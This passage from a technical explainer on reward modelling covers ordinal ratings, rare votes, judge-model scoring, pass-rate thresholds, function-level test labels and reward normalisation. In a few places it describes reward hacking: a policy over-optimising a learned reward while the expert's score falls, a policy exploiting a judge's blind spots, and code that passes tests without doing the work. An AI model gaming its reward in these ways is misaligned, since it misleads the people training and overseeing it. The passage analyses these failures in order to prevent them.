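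The cut-points measure how sharply raters separate the scores, but not how much the differences between scores matter. If a 1 means that an answer could make someone ill, $c_1$ does not reflect the severity of that harm. A developer who wants to avoid such answers more strongly has to build that preference into the reward.

Recent work on ordinal reward models for language models deals with graded comparisons, in which people choose the better response and mark how much better it is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that grades have a statistical advantage over plain choices, provided they match the population's preferences on average. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares cut-points that are symmetric around zero with freely learned ones, which can account for a tendency to favour the second response. For ratings of single responses, ordinal models are supported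 more by this reasoning than by direct tests.

### Rare positive votes

Suppose users press an app's heart button on 1,000 out of a million responses, or 0.1%. Most training batches of 128 would contain no hearts, so the developer keeps all 1,000 responses with a heart and only 9,000 of the others, which raises the share of hearts to 10%.

This changes what the classifier predicts. The developer kept one in 111 of the responses without a heart, so the odds of a heart in the training set are 111 times the real odds. Since $\log 111 = 4.71$, every log-odds the model learns is too high by that amount. In general, with a real share $b$ and a resampled share $q$,

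$$s_{\text{real}} = s_{\text{trained}} - \log\frac{q/(1-q)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

The correction is exact if the chance of keeping a response depended only on whether it had a heart. The table applies the correction to four responses.

| Response | Predicted chance after resampling | Real chance | Log-odds after resampling | Real log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1% | −2.20 | −6.91 |
| B | 50% | 0.9% | 0.00 | −4.71 |
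| C | 90% | 7.5% | 2.20 | −2.51 |
| D | 99% | 47% | 4.60 | −0.11 |

If the log-odds serve as the reward, the error doesn't change the best policy. It adds 4.71 to every response's reward, and adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt only changes $Z(x)$. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by its odds of getting a heart, then divides by $Z(x)$. Resampling makes all those odds 111 times larger, which makes $Z(x)$ 111 times larger too, so the factor cancels.

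If the probability is used as the reward, resampling changes the policy. D's true probability is about 40 percentage points higher than C's, and B's is 0.8 points higher than A's. After resampling, those gaps are 9 and 40 points. Training would then put much more weight on turning an A into a B, which hardly anyone would notice, than on turning a C into a D. No choice of $\beta$ fixes this, because resampling widens some gaps and narrows others. The developer has to subtract 4.71 from the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability before using it as the reward.

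Log-odds, however, exaggerate differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 16 responses and measured how much each response influenced training after normalisation. Responses with a predicted chance below 1% had 3.4 times the average influence when the reward was the log-odds and 1.9 times when it was the probability. They count the greater influence under log-odds as an advantage because extreme predictions are confident ones, but that is doubtful when votes are rare. A 0.01% chance of a heart and a 0.1% chance are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 91%, yet the evidence for the difference is 1 heart against 10 among 10,000 similar responses.

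### A missing vote is not a thumbs-down

In the heart example, the 999,000 responses without a heart include good ones whose readers never press buttons. A classifier that learns to tell hearts from everything else predicts a product:

$$P(\text{positive vote} \mid x,y) = P(\text{any vote} \mid x,y)\times P(\text{positive} \mid \text{vote}, x,y)$$

Suppose 60% of readers like a reply to someone whose dog has died, and 2% of those who like it press the heart. The reward model should predict a 1.2% chance of a heart. If 95% of readers like a spreadsheet formula but only 0.1% of them press the heart, it should predict 0.095%. The condolence then scores over twelve times as high as the formula, even though a smaller share of readers like it.

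If the chance that someone votes depends only on the prompt, it does little harm to a reward in log-odds. The probability of an upvote is the chance that someone votes times the chance that a voter approves. When votes are rare, the log-odds are close to the sum of the logs of these two chances, so the voting term adds about the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt. The reward is distorted when some responses attract more votes than others. If ending with "Let me know if this helped!" doubled the number of voters without changing anyone's opinion of the response, it would add about 0.69 to the reward.

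If an app has both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the developer can leave out responses without votes and train the model to predict whether a vote is up or down, weighting by the voting rates. The model's predictions for responses that nobody votes on are then extrapolations. An app with only a heart button has no negative votes, so the developer has to use all responses without a heart as the negative class, and the model predicts the probability that a response gets a heart. Meta's model of Love reactions works this way.

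### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

Public datasets of ratings and comparisons usually contain different prompts, responses and raters, so it is hard to tell from them which kind of feedback teaches a reward model more. NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons for one set of responses.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Each person rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, which made the scores more consistent.

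Raters' agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.47 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings for each response, and to 0.79 after they dropped the responses on which raters still differed widely. Some of this rise is automatic, since keeping the ratings that agree raises agreement. In all, the team discarded about half the annotations.

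They then trained a regression model with one output for each of the five qualities. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. With the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 starting model and the same loss, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% and the one trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer had only one rater per response, but its prompts and responses were also different, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more careful rating.

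For the direct test, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released comparisons of the same responses. After rating both, raters said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and they could not call a tie. The researchers gave these strengths the values $m = 1$, 2 and 3 and tried three Bradley-Terry losses, where $\Delta$ is the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other:

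$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The first ignores strength. The second demands a larger gap for a stronger preference, and the third gives a stronger preference more weight.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
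| Bradley-Terry, demanding a larger gap | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench, which is too little to matter because chance alone moves an accuracy of 93% by about half a point on 2,985 pairs. The researchers also chose their learning rates and final checkpoints by RewardBench score. When they removed 42 training prompts that shared wording with the benchmark, the 93.7% score fell to 93.3%. They conclude that the feedback format matters less than using all the information in it, which for comparisons includes the strength of the preference.

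The gain from combining the two is also small, but it is consistent with the raters' judgments. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparisons derived from the ratings don't capture these preferences, and adding a Bradley-Terry stage on those derived comparisons gave 92.9%, no better than regression alone.

The choice of responses in this test does not favour either format, but the two sets of judgments were not independent. The same people gave both in one sitting, and the correlation between preferences and differences in helpfulness was 0.90. Bansal and colleagues, who used separate raters, found far more conflict between ratings and preferences. RewardBench also measures only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, which is what a Bradley-Terry model learns to do. The regression model matched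 the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, and it also predicts how helpful each response is. NVIDIA's regression scores typically fell between 0 and 4, with 4 meaning perfectly helpful, while scores from its best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer who wants to keep only responses above a fixed standard can use the regression model.

### Asking about one quality at a time

A thumbs-up does not show what the person liked about a response. To address this, Wang and colleagues introduced binary flexible feedback in 2025, which attaches each yes-or-no judgment to a stated principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability". The reward model receives the prompt, the response and the principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its reward is $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$, which is close to the log-odds of the vote classifier.

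They found no dataset in this format, so they made one from written comments on about 40,000 pairs of responses. A language model extracted principles from the comments and had to point to the words that supported each one. The team dropped partly satisfied principles and kept only those on which all the raters had made a similar comment. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 training examples. Three people checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction on 88.9% of them.

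They used two harder benchmarks to compare the result with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| 70-billion-parameter reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
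| Yes or no, many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes or no, many principles, matched to each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Changing from comparisons to yes-or-no labels accounts for little of the gain, as the second row shows. Most of the JudgeBench improvement appears only when the researchers choose a principle for each category of test, which gives the model a hint that Bradley-Terry does not get. Some of these choices are odd. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which suggests they picked it for its score. The clearest advantage is on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style. Flexible principles reached 80.5% there, compared with 64.2% for Bradley-Terry. With 8-billion-parameter models, the overall advantage shrank to about one point on each benchmark.

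The labels were 64.6% "Yes". When the team discarded enough of the more common label to balance the labels for every principle, RM-Bench accuracy fell to 81.5% and JudgeBench accuracy did not change. Balancing removed half the data, so the drop may be due to the smaller dataset rather than the balance. A 64.6% share shifts the log-odds by only 0.6 from an even split, so the test gives little guidance about votes as rare as one in a thousand.

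### Absolute scores from comparisons

Comparisons are the most common public training data, but a developer often needs a score for one response. A Bradley-Terry model provides one, though adding any function of the prompt to its scores doesn't change its loss. Two recent methods use comparisons as the only human labels to train a model that writes a critique of a single response and then a score.

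*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge the preferred and rejected responses several times each. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 5, 7, 8 and 8, an average of 7, and the rejected one gets 4, 5, 6 and 7, an average of 5.5. In the simplest version, a judgment of the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, so the 7 and the two 8s earn 1 and the 5 earns nothing. A judgment of the rejected response earns a reward if its score is below the preferred response's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgments more likely. The model also writes criteria suited to each prompt before it scores the responses.

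Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use the Bradley-Terry formula instead of a cut-off. With $G$ judgments of each response, the $i$-th judgment of the preferred one earns

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\big(s^{c}_i - s^{r}_j\big),$$

where $s^c_i$ is its score and $s^r_j$ are the scores of the rejected response. In the same example the 5 earns 0.40, the 7 earns 0.77 and each 8 earns 0.89. The main purpose is to save computation. A model that judges pairs needs 120 judgments to compare 16 responses with one another, while a model that scores them singly needs 16.

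Neither method can determine the absolute quality of a response from comparisons alone. Adding 2 to all eight scores in the example changes none of the rewards, so the model cannot learn from the comparisons whether the two responses were both good or both bad. Any absolute meaning in the scores comes from how the model already used a score of 7 and from the ends of the scale. The scores can be compared among responses to the same prompt, which is enough for many training methods, but they must be checked against real ratings before they are used as a fixed standard across prompts.

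The benchmark results also do not test whether scores have absolute meaning, since they all compare responses to the same prompt. With 8 billion parameters and the same training data, Bradley-Terry scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%) but lower on RM-Bench (70.3% to 78.7%). The starting model scored 71.0% on RM-Bench before this training, so Bradley-Terry training slightly reduced its resistance to style. Jian and colleagues also used both reward models to pick the best of eight responses. When a small model wrote the responses, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons with a stronger model, against 14.7% for Bradley-Terry's picks and 14.2% for random ones. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both reward models' picks won 59.9%.

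### Noisy labels

A classifier can tolerate some random mistakes in the votes. If 10% of votes are flipped at random, a response that deserves 95% approval gets 86% and one that deserves 60% gets 58%, so the gap shrinks but the first response still scores higher.

Rating mistakes do more harm when they depend on the response. Suppose a fluent answer contains a false date. If 80% of readers miss the error and 90% of them approve of the answer, while 10% of the readers who notice the error approve, the answer gets a thumbs-up from 74% of readers. It then outranks a plain, correct answer that gets 70%.

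*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many labels in public datasets are wrong, using a program that flags likely mistakes. The program flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback (which a language model had rated), 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP (a dataset of forum answers). The last two figures probably overstate the error. HH-RLHF consists of about 160,000 comparisons, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, which suggests that they labelled each preferred response good and each rejected one bad. A rejected response can still be good, so many of those labels would be wrong even if every rater had chosen correctly.

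Pan and colleagues pair the recorded labels with the model's predictions. A pair has a small mismatch when the two texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. The method pairs only a chosen fraction of the data, keeping the total mismatch as small as possible, and leaves the rest out of the loss. In an artificial example, pairing 60% of the data left out all the bad labels. Pan and colleagues report better results than earlier noise-handling methods, but a developer has to guess the right fraction. The method also removes labels that contradict those of similar responses, which filters out careless clicks but can remove minority opinions too. It will miss the false date if readers consistently overlook such errors.

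A simpler method is to collect several judgments and drop the contested comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left out the 10% of comparisons with the widest disagreement. Putting them back lowered RewardBench accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the judgments instead of the three closest to each other lowered it to 92.3%. Since the benchmark has one agreed answer per pair, it cannot measure what a reward model loses when its training data excludes questions on which people differ.

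### Three checks

The first check is calibration, which means grouping held-out responses by their predicted chance of a thumbs-up and comparing each group's prediction with its actual share. For a resampled classifier, the correction should be applied before grouping. Among 10,000 responses with a corrected prediction of 0.9%, about 90 should have a heart, give or take 20, so a count of 45 would indicate a real error. For a regression model, responses with a predicted rating of 3 should average about 3. Scores can stay between 0 and 4, as NVIDIA's mostly did, and still be miscalibrated. If the reward is meant to apply to all responses, the held-out set should be a random sample of them judged by paid raters, because users' votes can only show calibration for the responses that users vote on.

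A reward model that predicts 80% for every response is perfectly calibrated if 80% of responses are good, but it is useless. Reward models should therefore also be tested on how well they rank responses to the same prompt, because accuracy over the whole dataset can hide a failure to do this. Suppose half the votes are on requests for recipes, with 95% thumbs-up, and half are on requests the chatbot declines, with 30%. A model that reads only the prompt would rank a random thumbs-up above a random thumbs-down 85% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would give every response to the same prompt the same score, so it would rank them no better than chance, and the policy would learn nothing from its reward. Training a second reward model on the prompts alone shows how much of the overall accuracy comes from differences between prompts.

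The last check tests the model on people who contributed nothing to the training data. The developer should split the data by person, because splitting it by response only tests new responses with familiar raters. A model can predict well for familiar raters but poorly for new ones when raters differ in strictness. Suppose a response has quality 4, and half of voters have a threshold of 0 while the other half have a threshold of 4. The lenient voters approve of it 98% of the time and the strict ones 50%, so a stranger's chance of approving is 74%. A model that knows each training voter's threshold but assumes the average threshold of 2 for strangers would predict 88%.

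Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. Among the earlier reward models that Song and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench but predicted only 56.6% of 10,200 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Random guessing would get about 50%. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scored only 81.7% on RewardBench but predicted 68.3% of the users' choices.

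## Using scores from tools and judge models

A reward model learns from human judgments, but some scores don't require them. A program can run code against a set of tests, check a final answer or simulate a design. A second language model, called a judge model, can grade a response. These scores are cheap enough to cover every response the policy writes during training. However, their errors differ from those in human ratings, and a judge model's output must be converted to a number before it can be used in training.

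### Noise, resolution and blind spots

Running the same tests on the same program nearly always gives the same result, so test scores have very little noise. Their resolution depends on the number of tests, since ten tests allow only eleven pass rates. Their main weakness is that they miss errors the tests don't cover. If no test uses an empty list, a program that crashes only on empty lists gets full marks, and repeating the tests cannot reveal the mistake. Simulators give finer scores, such as how far a robot walks, but these scores don't reflect anything missing from the simulation, such as a wet floor.

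Judge models give noisier scores than tools do. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories out of 100, and repeated gradings of the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5, the judge will put two stories that deserve scores 5 points apart in the wrong order about 22% of the time. Averaging six gradings of each story reduces this to about 3%.

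Averaging scores does not remove errors that the judge model makes every time, such as favouring long answers or missing a wrong date. Human raters share some errors too, but their preferences vary from person to person. A single judge model applies the same criteria to every response, so the policy can exploit any flaw in it more easily.

Judge models are also inconsistent between scoring responses separately and comparing them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) measured the agreement between judges' scores for single responses and their choices between the same responses. Agreement ranged from 46.0% to 60.6% for eight existing models and reached 65.5% for the paper's own judge, which was trained partly for consistency. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 gave two shortened versions of a sentence separate scores of 6 and 8, then called them a tie when it compared them. Both versions omitted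 that manufacturers "all around the globe" were involved, but the judge deducted more for this from one than from the other.

### Four ways to get a number from a judge model

One way to get a score from a judge model is to give it a scalar head, the single-number output that most reward models use. The head can produce any value, but it needs training on scored examples.

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge to write a number. Before it writes anything, the model assigns a probability $p(k|x,y)$ to each possible score $k$, and ordinary decoding picks the most probable one. A developer can also ask for a label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and use the probability of the first label as the reward. The last option is to average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

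$$\bar{k}(x,y) = \sum_k k\;p(k|x,y)$$

The differences show up when a judge grades three responses from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 is labeled "acceptable".

| Response | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Written number | Probability of "acceptable" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
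| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

The written number puts C first, although the judge gives C a 30% chance of deserving the lowest score. The written number also doesn't show the difference between A and B. The weighted average puts A first and gives B and C the same score, even though C is much riskier.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) derives the average from the general rule of reporting the number with the lowest expected error under the model's own probabilities. That number is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. A developer who cannot see the probabilities can approximate the mean by sampling the written score several times and averaging the samples.

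The weighted average is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) took weighted averages from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, without training it to grade, and their correlation with the reference scores averaged only 0.25 across four test sets. *RELISH* (2026) points out that written numbers are also sensitive to the format of the prompt.

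### Why 4 and 1 can be equally wrong

Developers usually train a judge to write scores the same way they train it to write words. If the correct score is $k^*$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p(k^*|x,y)$, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the correct score is 5, a judge that gives 5 a probability of 0.2 and 4 a probability of 0.8 therefore gets the same loss as one that gives 5 a probability of 0.2 and 1 a probability of 0.8.

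| | Cross-entropy loss | Weighted average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on a score of 4 | 1.61 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 on a score of 1 | 1.61 | 1.8 | 10.24 |

With unlimited data, a judge trained with cross-entropy would learn how often each response receives each score, so the probability-weighted average of the scores would be correct. With limited data, cross-entropy wastes information because it ignores that a label of 5 makes a score of 4 more plausible than a score of 1.

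Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, uses this information by training on the squared error of the weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(k^* - \sum_k k\;p(k|x,y)\Big)^2$$

If the judge's average score is 3 and the true score is 5, this loss raises the probability of 4 as well as 5, because both would pull the average up. It lowers the probability of 1 more than that of 2 if the two start out equally probable. But the loss depends only on the average, so a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has zero loss when the true score is 3. Its probabilities therefore may not show how uncertain it is.

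RAFT judges give a score immediately, while many judges first write out their reasoning. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik designed TRACT to train both parts. If $s$ is the written reasoning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\Big(k^* - \sum_k k\;p(k|x,y,s)\Big)^2 - \log p(s,k^*|x,y).$$

The first term trains the score, and the second trains the judge to write the reasoning and the correct score. The paper sets $\lambda = 1$.

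Training happens in two stages. The model first learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. It then writes its own reasoning and a score for every training example, and the researchers replace each score with the correct one. In the second stage, they train a fresh copy of the original model on this new dataset, because the finished judge will have to base its scores on its own reasoning, which may differ a lot from GPT-4's.

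| How they trained Mistral | Reasons first | Score used | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | Written number | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Written number | 0.557 |
| RAFT | No | Weighted average | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Yes | Weighted average | 0.556 |
| TRACT | Yes | Weighted average | 0.650 |

Training on numerical distance helped more than adding reasoning did. The first stage of TRACT alone did no better than ordinary training with reasoning, so the judge's own reasoning was essential to the final result. GPT-4 generated all of the roughly 100,000 training examples, including their "correct" scores, so the experiment mostly shows how well a small model can learn a larger one's grading. A judge that always scores two points too high would still get a perfect correlation of 1, so a developer who needs a fixed standard also has to check calibration.

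A judge can also learn distance through reinforcement learning, where it writes a score and receives a reward for being close. Yang and colleagues used

$$\text{reward} = \max\big(0,\; 2 - |k^* - k|\big).$$

If the correct score is 5, a judge gets a reward of 2 for answering 5, 1 for answering 4, and 0 for answering 3 or lower. The reward distinguishes 4 from 1 but not 3 from 1. On a scale from 1 to 10, most wrong scores would get 0, so a judge that was far off would have no signal for which way to adjust. Making the penalty grow with the error across the whole scale would fix this.

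The cut-off also affects predictions for responses that raters disagree about. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, predicting either extreme earns an average reward of 1, while predicting 3 earns 0. Under squared error, 3 would be the best prediction. Yang and colleagues did not test this reward separately. When they removed the whole reinforcement learning stage, which also rewarded correct comparisons, their judge's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell from 72.2 to 69.5 on human-labelled comparisons.

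### Probabilities that pile up at 0 and 1

When a judge model reasons before it labels a response, the label's probability can be almost binary rather than a fine-grained score. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 human preferences with written explanations. The judge wrote its reasoning about one response and then a quality label, and they used the probability of the positive label as the score.

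They found 42.3% of the probabilities below 0.1 and 46.0% above 0.9, with only 11.7% in between. They say this happens because the reasoning usually settles the label before the judge writes it. Once the judge has written "this answer is accurate and complete", the positive label is nearly certain, whether the answer is adequate or excellent. The probability then measures how well the label fits the reasoning, so two good responses get almost the same score.

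These figures do not show how many of the extreme probabilities were wrong, since some responses are clearly good or bad. Wang and colleagues did not report training a policy on this judge; their reinforcement learning experiments used judges that compare two responses. In the baseline, a response's reward was the probability that the judge preferred it to the one the policy would write by always choosing the most probable next word.

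They proposed counting wins instead. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each win adds 0.1 to a response's reward. In another version, the judge compares each response with eight fixed "anchor" responses from a reference model. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Reward from 8-billion-parameter models | Win rate after training |
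|---|---|
| Scalar head | 33.2% |
| Probability of preferring the response | 35.8% |
| Wins against the other responses | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight judgments | 41.3% |

An alternative is to sample the judge's reasoning several times and average the probabilities. If six of eight samples end in a confident yes and two in a confident no, the score is about 0.75. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges and the same number of judgments for each method, averaging reached a win rate of 30.1%, while scoring each response by its wins against the others reached 36.4%. This supports using comparisons, although a judge model also measured the win rates.

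Wins within a group, like other comparisons, do not measure absolute quality. Comparing responses with anchors preserves some of this information, because eight excellent responses can all beat the anchors. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method, but for a group of eight responses, they require fewer comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. Comparing the eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each with eight anchors takes 64.

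### A reward model that failed within 200 steps

A developer who can afford only a limited number of expert scores can train a cheaper model to predict the rest. Ye and Benton tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert and wrote a detailed critique and a score for each story. Another copy of Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate the expert and supplied the rewards.

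They compared two versions of this reward model. One learned to reproduce the full critique and score, while the other had a scalar head and learned only the scores. Both started with about 20,000 graded stories and received 10,000 new ones at each update, so they could learn from the policy's latest writing.

When the reward model was trained only on scores, each update brought its scores back into agreement with the expert's. Within 200 reinforcement learning steps, however, the policy was over-optimising again, raising the reward model's score while the expert's score fell. With the full critiques, the policy eventually matched the 39-point gain in the expert's average score that came from training directly on the expert's scores, and it needed about a third as many expert gradings.

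This is probably because a score gives little indication of what to imitate. A story might get 62 because of a weak ending or clichés, and the critique shows which. A reward model trained only on scores can rely on features that happen to go with good stories, such as unusual words, and the policy may then fill its stories with them. In a further experiment, Ye and Benton used the expert's written feedback without its scores, and the reward model did as well as one that had both, given the same amount of data. This suggests that the critiques carry most of the information.

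The comparison does not fully isolate the value of critiques, because the reward model with a scalar head also had no chance to reason before scoring. It covers one task, with one or two training runs per method and a language model in place of a human expert, so two hundred steps is not a safe limit for other projects. Keeping some expert gradings for monitoring is a better precaution. In related experiments with prompted reward models, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert gradings after every 50 steps and stopped if the expert's score had fallen significantly. They also tracked agreement between the expert and the reward model on responses to the same prompt, but found that positive agreement did not guarantee improvement.

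### Keeping a score or cutting it to pass or fail

Suppose a policy can write four programs for a task, each with a reference probability of 25%, and they pass 0, 60%, 90% and 100% of the tests. The developer could use the pass rate as the reward or give 1 only to programs that pass some threshold. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula for the best policy gives these probabilities:

| Pass rate | Reward is the pass rate | Pass means every test | Pass means at least half | Half pass rate, half passing every test |
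|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.7% | 0.7% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 98.0% | 33.3% | 90.8% |

If only a fully correct program is useful, the pass rate is a poor reward here, because the best policy still writes a broken program 43% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would favour the correct program more strongly but would also allow more drift. Thresholding the pass rate at one half is worse, because the correct program and the one that passes 60% of the tests then get the same reward.

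The strict threshold has a different problem: it gives every failed program the same reward of 0. If the policy writes a correct program only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct program, and the policy can't learn from those groups which attempt was closest. The pass rate still distinguishes a program that passes 90% of the tests from one that passes 60%. The last column combines the two by adding half the pass rate to a bonus of 0.5 for passing every test. This gives the correct program a much higher reward and still ranks the failures, though the support for it here is this arithmetic, not an experiment.

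Partial credit helps only if passing some of the tests represents progress. Suppose ten tests check whether a function recognises prime numbers, and six of them use numbers that are not prime. A function that always answers "not prime" passes 60% of the tests without examining its input. Grouping the tests by requirement and giving credit only when a whole group passes would prevent this.

Scores from judge models raise the opposite problem, because a cut-off can let a little noise flip a label. With the noise in Opus 4.1's gradings, a story that deserves 72 would fall below a cut-off of 70 about a third of the time, while one that deserves 85 almost never would. A developer who needs binary labels, for example to train with KTO, can leave out stories that score close to the cut-off. If the training method accepts numbers, the developer can use the scores directly, without a cut-off.

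### Testing one function at a time

Even a pass rate does not show which part of a program is wrong. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* by giving separate pass-or-fail labels to a program's functions. A language model first split a known correct solution into functions and wrote tests for each one. The researchers kept only the tests that the correct solution passed, and 83.2% of the testable functions had at least one test left.

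The model in training then filled in the functions eight times per problem. To label a function, the researchers swapped only that function into the correct solution and ran its tests, so a mistake elsewhere in the model's program could not affect the label. They also tested each complete program as usual.

They trained on both kinds of label with KTO, adding a loss for the functions to the loss for the whole program. This is possible because a response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so the part belonging to function $i$ is

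$$\beta\sum_{t\in i}\big(\log p_t - \log q_t\big),$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token $t$ after the text before it.

If a program fails because of one of its four functions, training on a single label for the whole program makes all four less likely. Training on a separate label for each function makes only the faulty one less likely and the other three more likely.

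With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the method gave small gains on hard problems and almost none on easy ones.

| Training | HumanEval | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 86.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| KTO on whole programs | 87.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO on programs and functions | 87.8% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Nechnech and colleagues report improvements over ordinary KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, but these are relative figures, and the absolute gains are 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points. The method did beat KTO on both hard benchmarks with each of three random seeds.

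There is stronger evidence that the labels mark real faults. The researchers took failing programs that had both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing functions with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

The function tests also caught errors that the original tests missed. Some programs passed every original test even though one of their functions failed its own, perhaps because of an edge case that the original tests didn't cover. When the researchers ignored function labels that disagreed with the program's result, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as ordinary KTO. The function tests miss some errors too, catching 92.6% of those that the researchers deliberately introduced into correct functions.

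A judge model can label the functions without tests, but training on its labels gave worse results than training on the test results, especially on the two hard benchmarks. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so it marked almost half the passing functions as failing. The overall agreement of 73.2% implies that about half the functions passed. With that mix, the judge's "pass" would match the tests about 90% of the time and its "fail" only about 66%.

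## Normalising rewards

Ratings run from 1 to 7, pass rates run from 0 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores fall in whatever range its training produced. Developers therefore usually shift rewards, rescale them or apply a nonlinear function to them before training a policy. Some of these changes leave the policy that training aims for unchanged, but others alter it a great deal, even when every response to a prompt keeps its rank.

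### Shifting and scaling

Suppose a developer replaces every reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a$ is positive. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a\,r(x,y)+b}{\beta}\right) = e^{b/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/a}\right).$$

The shift $b$ cancels against $Z(x)$, as before, while multiplying the rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the rewards raises the optimal policy's probability of the first response from 0.88 to 0.98, as halving $\beta$ would.

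Changing the reward scale also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which is easy to overlook. Converting ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 divides the differences between them by 6, so if a developer leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the KL penalty becomes six times as strong relative to the reward.

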